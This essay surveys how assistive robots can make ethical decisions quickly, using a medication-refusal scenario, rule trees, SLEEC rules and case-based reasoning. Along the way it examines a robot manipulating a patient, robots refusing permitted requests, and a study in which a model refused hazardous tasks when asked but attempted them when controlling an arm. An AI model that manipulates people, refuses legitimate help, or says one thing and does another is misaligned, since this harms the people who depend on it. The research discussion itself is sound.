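# Fast ethical decisions by robots that assist people

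## Why a robot helping someone has little time for ethical reflection

An assistive robot helps a particular person or the people around it. It may fetch things, guide visitors through a hospital, or remind someone to take medicine. Sometimes helping is morally awkward, because the person does not want the help or because helping in one way means failing in another. Machine ethics is the study of how machines should handle moral considerations, including what a robot should do in such cases. In a home or a hospital, how long the robot takes to decide also matters.

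In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, Jason Wilson gives the example of Patty, who lives with a robot called SAM. It is important that Patty takes her medicines at set times, and one of SAM's tasks is to remind her. In the example, she is distressed and does not want to take them. Wilson takes the case from Wilson, Scheutz and Briggs (2016), *Reflections on the Design Challenges Prompted by Affect-Aware Socially Assistive Robots*, a chapter built on fictional scenarios about a robot that assists a person with Parkinson's disease.

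SAM could manipulate Patty. If she has grown attached to the robot, it could cry, or threaten to shut down unless she takes the pills. This might get her to take them on time without physical force, but it would exploit her affection and bypass her own judgement about the medicine. Wilson thinks this is clearly not how anyone hopes robots will behave.

SAM could also give her the medicine by force. This serves her health, at least in the short run, and Wilson notes that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the good they produce, might favour whatever gets the task done. Yet if Patty has said no and resists, the act could amount to battery, and many people think it worse to harm someone as a means to an end than to cause the same harm as a side effect. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied a similar case in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*. In four experiments with a total of 2,150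 participants, people read about a doctor who orders a nurse, human or robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants accepted forced medication less from the robot than from the human, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the refusal. The pattern held whether the story described the robot as competent or incompetent, and whether the patient lived or died afterwards. These are reactions to written stories, and what the public will accept may differ from what is right for Patty, but a designer would still need a very good reason to let a robot use force.

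Reasoning with Patty seems better. SAM could explain why the timing matters, which treats her as someone able to weigh reasons and takes her health into account. But this may not work, because explanation does not always relieve fear, and pressing the point with someone in distress can itself be unkind.

SAM could instead listen, echoing her worries back to her or encouraging her to talk. Wilson's planned decision system, which weighs actions partly by empathy, might well rank this above arguing with her. Listening respects both her feelings and her refusal. Wilson grants that listening has poor near-term prospects, since the pills may stay in the box past the time they are due. But SAM may gain her trust, which could make the next conversation easier.

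### Conflict, time and the default

Medical ethics commonly uses four principles, which Laakasuo and colleagues list as respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Patty's refusal brings respect for autonomy into conflict with doing good. If the robot stands by in silence, the dose remains untaken and the distress unanswered. An ethical conflict is a situation like this, in which every available action, including doing nothing, goes against something that matters morally.

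Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, write the structure down in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Let O stand for "it is obligatory that" and ◇ for "it is physically possible that". A moral dilemma then consists of three statements:

O A, O B, ¬◇(A ∧ B)

Suppose an agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. The principle that "ought" implies "can", usually credited to Kant, gives O A → ◇A. From O A and O B it follows that O(A ∧ B), and hence that ◇(A ∧ B), which contradicts the assumption that the agent cannot do both. A robot that reasoned strictly from these premises would reach a contradiction instead of an action. Scheutz and Malle leave open whether genuine dilemmas exist. For engineering purposes, it is enough that two requirements appear to conflict and that obeying one means breaking the other.

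Deliberation means comparing options before acting by thinking through the reasons for them or their consequences. Decision schemas and heuristics are ways of acting without it. A decision schema is a stored pattern that links a recognisable kind of situation to a response, so that recognising the situation nearly settles the choice. An experienced nurse is using something like a schema when a frightened patient pushes a cup away and the nurse sits down beside the bed before thinking about it. The term "schema" comes from psychology, and roboticists have not agreed on a single use of it. A heuristic is a simple decision procedure that ignores some of the information to be quick. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2010) adds in *Moral Satisficing* that a heuristic does not optimise, meaning that it never computes the best of all options.

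The time budget is the time between noticing a conflict and the last moment when acting still helps. Wilson gives no times for Patty's dose. Suppose it is due at 8:00, still works if she takes it by 8:30, and she refuses at 8:05. SAM then has twenty-five minutes to resolve the problem of the dose, which is a long time for a computer, but much less time to answer Patty. If she says she is frightened and SAM says nothing for half a minute, the silence is already a response, and probably a bad one. One refusal can therefore require both a slow decision and a fast one, and an argument about speed may apply to only one of them.

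A robot also needs a default action, the thing it does when it has reached no decision, such as stopping, waiting or calling someone.

### A quick procedure, worked through once

A fast-and-frugal tree is a heuristic simple enough to run by hand. It consists of questions in a fixed order, and at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision, with no further questions. A well-known example sorts patients who may be having a heart attack. If the electrocardiogram shows a certain change, the patient goes to the coronary care unit without further checks. Otherwise, the doctor checks whether chest pain is the main complaint. If it is not, the patient goes to an ordinary bed. If it is, the doctor does a last check for a handful of other risk factors.

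A designer could write a tree of the same shape for SAM:

1. Would a late dose put Patty in danger within the hour? If yes, call the nurse. If no, go on.
2. Is Patty refusing or upset? If no, repeat the reminder. If yes, go on.
3. Is there still time before the dose stops being useful? If yes, listen to her and ask again later. If no, call the nurse and record the missed dose.

At 8:05 SAM looks up the prescription and finds that a half-hour delay is not dangerous, so it moves to the next check. Patty has said no in a shaking voice, so it moves to the last check. Twenty-five minutes remain, so SAM chooses to listen to her. It has used these three facts and ignored everything else, including why she is afraid, what happened yesterday and how each option would affect her trust. It has not compared manipulating her with reasoning with her, or predicted anything.

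This tree has three yes-or-no questions and four exits, whereas a full decision tree, which asks every question on every branch, would have 2³ = 8. The saving depends on the order of the questions, and choosing that order involves a moral judgement. If the designer had put Patty's refusal first, with an exit marked "leave her alone", SAM would have stopped there even when a missed dose could kill her. With danger first, SAM calls the nurse if the delay is dangerous enough, before considering what Patty wants. Someone has to think through the order before the robot enters the house. Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, designed a more flexible system for their medication robot, a small humanoid called Nao. According to the trade site AZoRobotics, it balances the risk of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy, and backs off when the risk is low, as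 with a painkiller.

Gigerenzer argues that a tree like SAM's often gains speed without losing accuracy. The classical way to choose is to compute an expected value for each option, EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ, by multiplying the probability of each consequence by its value and adding the results. This finds the best option in what the statistician Jimmy Savage called a small world, where all the alternatives, consequences and probabilities are known. Outside a small world, the probabilities are estimates, and errors in them can lead to worse choices than a crude rule would. Gigerenzer's favourite example is investment, where splitting money equally among N funds beat an optimising method that had ten years of stock data to learn from. With fifty funds, the optimising method would need about five hundred years of data to do better than the equal split.

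It is uncertain how far the investment result applies to Patty. Her bedroom is not a small world, and nobody can reliably quantify the harm to her trust. But an investor finds out at the end of the year which method earned more, and there is no comparable measure of kindness or respect. Gigerenzer himself offers the comparison as an analogy, within a theory of how people behave and how to help them reach their goals. The investment result does show that we can't assume more calculation will give a better answer.

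### The argument for speed

A robot helping someone has little time to deliberate because the situation changes while it thinks. Patty may leave the room, calm down or become frantic, and an option that was open at 8:05 may be gone by 8:10. The roboticist Matthias Scheutz gives an example with much less time in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. A boy runs into the street after a ball, and a self-driving car cannot brake in time. Swerving would send it into a parked car with someone inside, and even the right decision would be useless if it came two seconds later.

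Gathering more information does not reliably help, because it takes time and can itself do harm. Scheutz imagines a military transport robot carrying wounded people that has to decide whether to go back for missing soldiers. A detour to find out how strong the enemy is would put the wounded at risk. Designers also cannot compute every answer beforehand, because robots work in what Scheutz calls open worlds, where unforeseen people, objects and events turn up. This is as much a problem for stored responses, such as schemas, as for slow reasoning, because stored responses are also prepared in advance.

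A robot cannot avoid an ethical decision by waiting until it is sure, because doing nothing is also a choice. Scheutz shows this by patching a simple control rule that tells the robot to do A in situation S. A turns out to be wrong in S, so the designer adds a list of forbidden actions that includes A. The robot then stands still, which may be just as wrong, so the designer also forbids inaction and has the robot pick the best remaining action. In a real conflict, every option is forbidden, so the rule returns no answer and the robot stands still, even though the designer has forbidden that. Letting the robot fall back on the action with the highest utility does not fix this, because its utility function may not reflect how serious each wrong is.

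Stopping can even injure people directly, though most engineers would think of it as safe. In a hypothetical but plausible example from Scheutz, a warehouse delivery robot stops as soon as its sensors detect a worker nearby, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it.

Defaults strongly affect people's choices. Gigerenzer reports that 99.9 per cent of French and Austrian citizens are potential organ donors, compared with about 12 per cent of Germans. He attributes the gap mainly to the law, which requires the French and Austrians to opt out and Germans to opt in. A default constrains a robot more than it does a citizen, who can override it by filling in a form. If a robot is still deliberating when its time budget runs out, it always performs the default action, however promising its unfinished reasoning was.

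Thinking about consequences also has no natural end. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this in *Cognitive Wheels* with three imaginary robots. The first, R1, needs a battery that is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon and comes with it. R1 had this fact in its memory but did not infer that the bomb would move too. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls and is starting to work out how often the wheels will turn. The next model, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while it is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

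This is the broad version of the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* separates it from a narrower puzzle in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A logical description of what actions change must also include what they don't change, such as the fact that painting a cup does not move it. With M actions and N properties of the world, that takes almost M × N extra statements. Logicians have more or less solved the narrower puzzle by formalising the assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

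The broad problem is deciding which facts are relevant, which depends on what the robot is trying to do. A robot taking a cup from a cupboard can ignore the room temperature, but not a spoon resting in the cup. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The facts relevant to SAM's decision would include the effect of the pill, Patty's trust, tomorrow's dose, and whether giving way today makes a refusal next week more likely, and the list has no obvious end.

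One answer is that people miss consequences too, so a robot may cut its search short. Fodor replied that the robot has to stop at the right point, and that finding this point already requires knowing what is relevant. This seems correct as philosophy, but it troubles an engineer less, because SAM needs only a cut-off that works tolerably well for one person's medicines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that people who just want to build useful programs need not share the worry. In addition, the debate developed around robots that store facts as sentences and draw inferences from them. R1D1 therefore poorly represents a robot that plans with a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text), because such a model picks out salient facts by learned association. The model can still overlook the spoon, and if it reasons at length before answering,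 somebody still has to decide how long it may reason.

All this matters because ethical conflicts are not rare. Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can turn into one, not just decisions about runaway trolleys or on battlefields. A decision that affects several people becomes an ethical conflict if its outcomes are changed so that every option harms someone. Scheutz and Malle add that when doing A and not doing A would each hurt somebody, the robot has a dilemma as soon as a person orders it to do A or to refrain.

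Scheutz and Malle's main example is a home-care robot looking after someone who can hardly move. After a terrible night, the patient is in severe pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot has a duty to keep the pain low and a duty to get a remote supervisor's permission before giving any drug. It knows the drug would be harmless, but the wireless connection is down and the supervisor does not answer. Scheutz and Malle point out that "ought implies can" might free the robot from the second duty. Since it cannot get permission, it is not obliged to, and it may give the painkiller and justify itself afterwards. The argument is neat but a little alarming, because a safety rule that lapses whenever the network fails gives no protection while the supervisor is out of reach.

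The example makes it easy to believe that caring for someone leads to conflicts through ordinary events like a bad night and a dropped connection. However, the recipe shows only that any situation could become a conflict, while the argument for speed depends on how often conflicts occur. If they do recur in ordinary tasks, a robot that stops to think about each one will repeatedly delay helping a person who depends on it. But designers can also anticipate conflicts that recur. The more ordinary Patty's refusal is, the easier it should be to think about it beforehand, and the less it resembles the open-ended predicament of Dennett's robots.

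In its strongest form, the argument starts from the fact that a person's need for help sets a time limit the robot cannot extend. If the robot is still deliberating when time runs out, the result is the default action, just as if it had not deliberated at all, and in an ethical conflict the default action wrongs somebody. The robot cannot count on finishing in time because there are always more relevant considerations, and it will face this problem daily because care work keeps producing conflicts. It therefore needs some way to reach an acceptable answer before it has finished thinking. The argument does not show that the quick answer is a good one, or how much useful thinking a robot could do within the limit, which has to be measured. Scheutz, who supplies two of the premises, wants robots to do *more* explicit moral reasoning, and he lists reaching a sound decision within a time limit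 as an unsolved problem.

Researchers have proposed five ways of handling ethical decisions quickly. The first is to write rules in advance, including their exceptions, so that the robot only has to check them before it acts. The second is to have the robot respond at once from cases it has learned and reflect on the response afterwards. The third is to give the robot a simulator, so that it can predict on the spot what each possible next action would lead to. The fourth is to match the amount of thought to the case, so that the robot thinks little about a familiar refusal and more about a strange one. The fifth is to leave the ethical choice to people and have the robot carry out what Patty, her carers or its designers have decided.

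## Rules written in advance and checked before acting

Writing rules in advance lets people do the moral thinking when nobody is in a hurry. Nurses, patients, lawyers and engineers can argue for months about when Patty's refusal should outweigh her health. At 8:05 SAM only has to check which conditions in their rules hold. Anyone can read the rules before the robot enters the house to find out what it will do if Patty cries, and an investigator can later retrace which condition led to which action.

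Weighing someone's privacy against her safety is an ethical choice, not a technical one, so the rules' legitimacy matters too. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* that consulting the people affected gives the rules a legitimacy they would otherwise lack, even if some disagreement remains. Handing the question to a machine would not end the argument, in their view, because people would dispute the machine's authority instead.

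A program that writes software can work in a sandbox, a sealed-off area where its mistakes do no damage. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that no sandbox contains a physical action and that many such actions are irreversible, which is another reason for robots to check before acting. Its robot system, Thea, runs fixed checks in the part of the system that carries out commands, so the AI model planning the robot's movements cannot skip or override them. The main check takes a fresh distance reading before the robot's base moves, and shortens or blocks the movement if there is not enough room. Safety around people, where most ethical conflicts arise, is still an open problem for Thea.

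### A robot that fetches objects

Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Good Things Come in Trees*, designed a set of rules for a household robot that fetches objects on request. The rules form a behaviour tree, a control program that runs through checks and actions in a fixed order until one of them determines what to do. Designers tag the objects beforehand. They tag a knife as "dangerous", and use "mind-altering" for risky things that people swallow, including any medicine they could overdose on. The tags are meant to avoid the frame problem by marking which requests need care.

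The robot brings an object only if the request passes five policies:

1. The object ordering policy concerns what the person asked for last. A request for a dangerous object starts a cool-down of 30 minutes, and a request for a mind-altering one starts a cool-down of four hours. During a cool-down some requests are closed off, such as anything to do with vehicles after a mind-altering substance, and others need extra checks.
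2. The emotional policy places the person on a grid of valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how strongly the body is reacting). The red zone is mostly extreme anger, the orange zone includes extreme sadness, the yellow zone covers milder bad moods, and the green zone is safe.
3. The object category policy covers matters such as age, allergies and whether an adult is present with a child. Children under five get nothing from the robot.
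4. The personal policy lets an administrator reserve objects for particular people.
5. The context policy requires the person's answers, and sensor readings such as which room they are in, to fit the object's normal use.

Suppose an adult who lives in the house storms into the kitchen at 6:00 and asks for a knife. The robot first records who she is, what she last requested, her mood and her surroundings in a shared memory called a blackboard. The knife is dangerous, so a 30-minute cool-down begins. Her face and voice put her in the red zone, where the robot refuses dangerous objects to nearly everyone, including adults of the household. Violating one rule is enough for a refusal, so the robot declines, which restarts the cool-down. If she comes back calm at 6:20, she is no longer in the red zone, but the cool-down is still running, so the robot will need some sign that she is about to cook.

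The rules are clear enough for a reader to find a mistake in them. When the robot refuses an object, it resets the current cool-down to the length set for that object. Suppose the robot had brought the same woman a sedative at 5:00, which would rule out the car keys until 9:00. If she then angrily asked for a knife at 6:00, the robot would refuse, and the rules, taken literally, would replace that cool-down with one ending at 6:30. She could then get the car keys sooner. Tuttösí and colleagues surely did not intend this, and one extra line would fix it, but it shows that even a few policies can interact in ways their designers miss. The paper proposes a design and reports no test, in simulation or on a robot, so nobody knows how often the robot would refuse wrongly.

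Tuttösí and colleagues defend erring on the side of refusal because the average user can fetch the object herself, so a refusal leaves her no worse off than if she had no robot. This is a fair reply if the woman in the kitchen can walk to the drawer, but then the refusal also protects nobody. It keeps the knife from her only if she cannot walk, and in that case a mistaken refusal leaves her without help. People with impaired mobility are among those such robots are supposed to serve. A robot with these rules might also refuse Patty the dose that SAM had been trying to get her to take, if she changed her mind at 8:20 and asked for her pills while still very upset.

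Refusing can also harm a robot's relationship with the people it assists. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robot refusals, is based on the concern that blind obedience endangers people and flat refusal loses their trust and cooperation. *CATWAY* (2026), a system for deciding when a robot should act, ask or refuse, cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. Written rules can include responses between obeying and refusing. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests robots' AI models on several of these, such as asking a question, going ahead under stated safety limits, or calling a person. A designer could replace most of the refusals in the fetching robot's tree with one of these responses.

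### Rules that carry their exceptions

SLEEC rules have this flexibility because each one includes its own exceptions. The letters stand for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural, the kinds of norms that people draw the rules from. Townsend and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps someone dress at home. In the first draft of one rule, the robot opens the curtains whenever the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy but may expose her, so the drafters add that if she is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. The refusal might upset her badly, so they also add that if she is highly distressed, the robot opens them after all. These exceptions are called hedge clauses, and each one records how people decided in advance to balance competing values.

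Distress gets this user what she asked for, whereas it gets the woman in the kitchen a refusal. Both choices are defensible, because open curtains are less dangerous than a knife, but they show that "take emotion into account" is not yet a rule. (Distress also comes in degrees, which is why *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) recasts the curtain rule in fuzzy terms.)

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot that helps patients with diabetes at a rehabilitation centre keep to their diet and exercises.

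| Situation | Normal response | Exceptions, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is ready to train | Greet them in their language and start | Patient cares about privacy: close the door as well. Room too warm: ask to keep the door open. Permission not asked: do nothing |
| Patient has agreed to an open door | Greet them and start | None |
| Room too warm, patient wants the door closed | Close the door and alert the nurse | None |
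| Patient is not exercising during training | Show the next exercise after one minute | Too few repetitions: encourage. Already encouraged: ask on the screen what they want. Physical problems from the exercise: suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| Patient complains of tiredness while exercising | Encourage | Patient prefers silence: do nothing |
| Someone asks for the patient's data | Share it | No consent, or person unauthorised: refuse and explain |
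| Patient asks for food outside mealtimes | Explain why not | Low glucose: give an approved snack and inform the nurse |
| Mealtime, patient not ready | Remind them to eat | Asleep: wake them gently, and alert the nurse if this fails within five minutes. In REM (dreaming) sleep: let them sleep and inform the nurse. Risk of dangerously low blood sugar: alert the nurse |
| Mealtime, patient ready | Deliver the meal | Patient wants something outside the diet: explain the diet and deliver the planned meal. Training results allow a change, or patient is particularly distressed: deliver a different approved food |

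The order of the exceptions matters. Write C₀ for the situation, C₁ and C₂ for the conditions of two exceptions, and O₀, O₁ and O₂ for the matching responses. The robot then follows this scheme:

C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

The robot moves down the list of conditions as long as each one holds, then performs the response attached to the last one that held. For example, if a patient stops after six of ten repetitions, the robot encourages him. If he stops again, it asks on its screen whether he would like to rest. If his knee hurts, it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not call a nurse for someone who merely lacked motivation.

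If a patient completes all ten repetitions and then feels the same pain, the robot shows him the next exercise a minute later, because it checks for pain only when a patient has done too few repetitions. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that other parts of the robot's programming must handle severe physical problems. The mealtime rule has a similar gap. As published, its alert for low blood sugar applies only to a patient in REM sleep, so a patient at the same risk in any other stage of sleep may first get five minutes of gentle waking. The last exception in the top row also looks like a mistake. As printed, it has the robot do nothing if it has not yet asked for permission, so the robot would never ask.

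Four experts reviewed the rules in interviews and suggested improvements, several of which went into the final version. All four were academics in computing-related fields who had published on SLEEC rules. A nurse might have spotted the blood-sugar problem sooner, and the method allows a team to consult one.

### What enforcement costs

The enforcement software runs alongside the robot's ordinary programming. One component converts the robot's sensor readings into conditions such as "the patient is not exercising". When a condition changes, a second component runs a formal model of the nine rules to work out which responses are due. A third translates those responses into tasks, which override the robot's existing plans.

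De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software on 750 random combinations of conditions, each paired with the response that the rules require. It produced the expected response in all 750. The whole loop added 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, a delay too short for Patty to notice when she says she is frightened. Evaluating the rules took only 1.68 milliseconds of that time.

In a further 5,500 cases with artificial rule sets, the time spent evaluating rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Sets of around 300 clauses still took less than 300 milliseconds, and the rehabilitation robot's set has 23.

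These results support the claim that checking rules is fast. But the expected responses came from the same rules and logic that the software uses, so the perfect score shows only that the software follows its rules, including the faulty ones. The test program also supplied the conditions directly, so the 76 milliseconds exclude the time a robot needs to work out whether a patient is distressed, and the score excludes any mistakes it makes in doing so. On a real humanoid, De Sanctis and colleagues demonstrated only the rule about pauses in training, without its time limits.

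### Conflicts and gaps

Rules that each make sense can be impossible to obey together. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes two rules for a home-care robot. After a smoke alarm, it must call the emergency services within two minutes. After a fall, it must call them within four minutes if the person assents, and otherwise must not call during those four minutes. Suppose someone falls at 8:00 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 8:01. The alarm rule requires a call by 8:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 8:04. Shortening the ban to one minute resolves the conflict, because the robot can then call from 8:01.

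The fall rule has a worse fault. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule forbids the robot from calling for help when she needs it most. The revised rule requires assent only from a responsive person, so the robot must be able to tell whether someone is responsive. It could ask "Are you okay?" and watch for a reaction.

Engineers can find such faults with *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a tool that searches a rule set for conflicts, redundant rules, gaps and excessive restrictions. Other software checks a robot's design against the rules. In one example, it found a design in which the robot would finish fetching pasta ingredients before responding to a fall. Writing rules down has a serious advantage because engineers can use these tools to find conflicts before an emergency.

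A program can show that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which takes priority. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) discusses a patient who wears health sensors. She asks the system to stop monitoring her and keep her condition private while her readings show high risk. One rule requires an alert to her caregiver and another blocks it. Silva Junior and colleagues would treat safety as non-negotiable and let the people concerned negotiate over values such as privacy. Those people would still have to decide how much risk turns a private matter into a safety matter.

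The tools also can't find a problem that nobody described to them. Townsend and colleagues admit that no drafting process can guarantee a complete list of exceptions, and they cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. The enforcement software treats the robot's situation as ethically acceptable when no rule applies, on the assumption that the rule set is complete. If the set is incomplete, the software can't distinguish a situation that nobody anticipated from an acceptable one. The fetching robot has the same weakness. If nobody has tagged a heavy glass vase as dangerous, the robot will probably give it to the furious woman in the kitchen if she asks for it.

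Defenders can reply that people add exceptions as unexpected cases arise, and that the enforcement software accepts new rules while the robot is running. This is a good answer for common refusals like Patty's, but it is less reassuring for the first person whose situation the rules don't cover.

### Constitutions

Designers can try to cover more cases by writing a constitution, a list of broader rules that they put into a language model's instructions. The model checks whether an action would violate any of them. It can apply a rule such as "do not endanger people" to a vase that nobody tagged.

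Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, tested this with dilemmas that a language model generated from its memory of 824 works of science fiction and writing about AI. The main comparison used 189 possible answers to dilemmas from six of those works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *WALL-E*. The human labellers, a pool of three people, fully agreed on these answers. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model long since superseded, matched the human labels 79.4 per cent of the time with no constitution and 95.8 per cent with the best one, a lightly amended version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. When the model was instructed to swap its ideas of good and bad in a second test, agreement was 23.3 per cent with no constitution and 92.3 per cent with the constitution that best resisted the instruction.

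The improvement in the ordinary test is smaller than it looks. With a constitution, the model had to judge whether an answer violated it, which Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge is easier than judging whether an answer is desirable, the task it had without one. The single line "Do what is best for humanity" raised the score to 91.0 per cent, which is about seven-tenths of the full gain, so the content of the rules can explain only part of the improvement. The two best scores also belong to different constitutions. The amended Three Laws scored only 45.0 per cent in the second test, while the constitution that scored 92.3 per cent has 128 amended rules and more than 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Reading it before each action would slow a robot down, and few patients would inspect it. Sermanet and colleagues offer their constitutions for research only, and want people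 to review any constitution before a robot uses it.

A larger worry is that the model was judging written answers. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) put a model in control of a cheap robot arm and gave it hazardous tasks involving vitamins, a cat or a knife. When asked beforehand and shown the same camera images, the model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. When controlling the arm, it attempted all 15 hazardous tasks and completed four, and most of the failures were due to clumsiness. Fifteen trials is a small sample, but the difference is large. *SayDo* (2026) compares six set-ups, from plain chat to full robot control, to separate the possible causes of this gap. Until someone closes it, a constitution's high score on written questions is weak evidence about what a robot will do.

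A fixed check outside the model, like Thea's, avoids this problem because it does not depend on the model retaining its principles while it works. But the check needs conditions that sensors can measure reliably, such as distance to a wall. It is much less clear that sensors can reliably detect distress.

### Whose rules

Writing rules in advance assumes that people can agree on them. Vanderelst and Willems announced a survey to find out how people think a care robot should rank its priorities. If most respondents agreed, designers could build in those rules, but if answers varied widely, users might have to tune their robots substantially before using them.

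In an online survey of this kind, 223 people in the United States considered Annie, a patient who refuses her medicine, and marked which of twelve robot responses they would permit for each of eight illnesses. For about half of the combinations of response and illness, more than three-quarters of respondents gave the same answer. They accepted repeating the request and rejected physically restraining her, whatever the illness. For the most severe illnesses, they also accepted telling a doctor or someone she trusts. They disagreed about how far a robot may limit her freedom when the illness is severe, such as acute schizophrenia or advanced Parkinson's disease. A designer could derive several usable rules from these answers, but only for the easier cases. Agreement might be higher for a real robot in a known setting, since respondents had to imagine most of the details.

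Townsend and colleagues do not count lasting disagreement as failure, because the drafters can still identify it and write a policy for what the robot does in the meantime. Someone still has to make the final decision on that policy. Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) notes that the patient, a hospital or a worried relative might have bought the robot. The fetching robot lets its administrator mark objects, including medication, as personal, and later users cannot undo this. If Patty's son set up the robot, he could put her own tablets out of her reach. The rule would at least be written down, so Patty could object to it if someone showed it to her.

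## Quick responses learned from cases, with reflection afterwards

A robot that learns from cases can respond to a situation for which nobody wrote a rule, provided it resembles a case the robot has stored. The stored cases work as decision schemas, so once SAM recognises Patty's refusal as the kind that calls for listening, it has little left to decide. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, wants robots to make urgent moral decisions this way and examine them afterwards.

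Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, begins with three demands on moral judgement. It must often be made quickly, and it must handle situations so complex that no simple rule separates right from wrong in all of them. Kuipers compares the boundary between right and wrong to a fractal, a shape whose edge shows new detail at every magnification, so a simple line can only approximate it. Judgement must also improve through learning, because nobody could write down that much detail in advance.

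In Kuipers's view, none of the main ethical theories meets all three demands alone. Rules are quick, but they always have exceptions. Weighing consequences properly is slow. In medical decision analysis, for example, experts list the possible outcomes, search the literature for probabilities and interview the patient about her values before they calculate anything. Patty's dose would be long overdue by then. Virtue ethics holds that people become good through practice and example, and a robot's stored cases are a natural counterpart to this. Kuipers therefore combines the three theories at different speeds. The robot first responds by matching the situation to cases and simple rules. When it has time, it works out whether the consequences were good or bad. More slowly still, it forms general rules and new concepts from many cases, and learns from the people around it.

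The reflection in this design comes too late for the decision that prompted it. If SAM briskly repeats the reminder and Patty bursts into tears, its analysis may help it do better tomorrow, but it can't help her in that moment. (A robot that decides how much to think before acting is a different proposal.) This is tolerable when the mistake is a clumsy reminder but not when it is forced medication, so a designer would want to rule out some actions from the start. Kuipers also suggests that one robot's moral experience could be copied to others, which people cannot do with theirs. Lessons would spread quickly, but Patty could suffer from a mistake whose lessons mostly benefit strangers.

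It is also unclear how reliably the robot's reflection would find its mistakes. *Human-like Morality and Ethics for Robots* (Kuipers, 2016) bases an earlier version of the design on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. According to Haidt, people make most moral judgements by quick intuition, then reason mainly to justify them to others. Their own reflection seldom changes their minds, though other people's examples and arguments can change their intuitions over time. In the 2016 version, the robot's reflection likewise serves more to justify its response than to revise it, whereas the 2018 version relies on reflection to find mistakes. If SAM's reflection worked as Haidt describes, SAM would approve most of its own responses and store them as good examples. Correction would then have to come from other people, and a robot that lives with one patient meets few of them. A nurse who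 reviewed the week's responses with SAM might provide enough correction.

### Finding the nearest case

Kuipers writes a case as ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩, where S is the situation, A the action someone took, S′ the situation that resulted, and v a verdict on the whole. The robot describes its present situation by a set of features and finds the most similar stored cases. It then repeats or adapts an action with a good verdict and avoids one with a bad verdict. Afterwards it judges the result and adds the new case to the store. This is case-based reasoning, a long-established method in AI.

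Suppose SAM has three cases, all with good verdicts, and scores each feature from 0 to 10:

| Case | Distress | Danger of a late dose | Confusion | What SAM did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | Repeated the reminder |
| B | 8 | 2 | 1 | Listened and asked again later |
| C | 3 | 9 | 8 | Called the nurse |
| Patty at 8:05 | 7 | 4 | 8 | Not yet decided |

A common measure of similarity is the straight-line distance between two descriptions, d = √Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², where xᵢ and yᵢ are their scores on feature i. If SAM records only distress and danger, Patty's distance is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.2 from case B, 5.1 from case A and 6.4 from case C. Case B is nearest, so SAM listens.

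If SAM also records confusion, the distances become 8.7 from A, 7.3 from B and 6.4 from C, and SAM calls the nurse. Confusion matters morally because a refusal carries less weight if Patty does not understand what she is refusing. But changing a feature's scale, which has no moral significance, can affect the response just as much. If SAM leaves out confusion again and scores danger from 0 to 100 while distress stays on its old scale, the distances are 11 from A, 20 from B and 50 from C. SAM then repeats the reminder, which is its third different response to the same refusal using the same three cases.

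Designers can put all the features on a common scale, but they still have to decide how much each one counts, which is an ethical choice that looks technical. Written rules at least state such choices. A robot that retrieves cases can explain itself by pointing to case B. A nurse could then check which precedent SAM followed, but she would not learn why distress should count for as much as danger. Scheutz and his colleague Arnold want moral decisions to be explicit and traceable, so they would ground a robot's ethics in duties and consequences. Kuipers replies that they underestimate how complex the world is and how much a robot has to learn before it can summarise that world in a few concepts.

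The choice of features also affects what the robot learns from its mistakes. Suppose SAM records only distress and danger, listens to Patty, and later hears from the nurse that Patty was too confused to know what the pills were for. SAM stores the case with a bad verdict. The case contains nothing about confusion, so reflection has made SAM's decisions worse. It will now avoid listening to the next person who is just as frightened but clear-headed.

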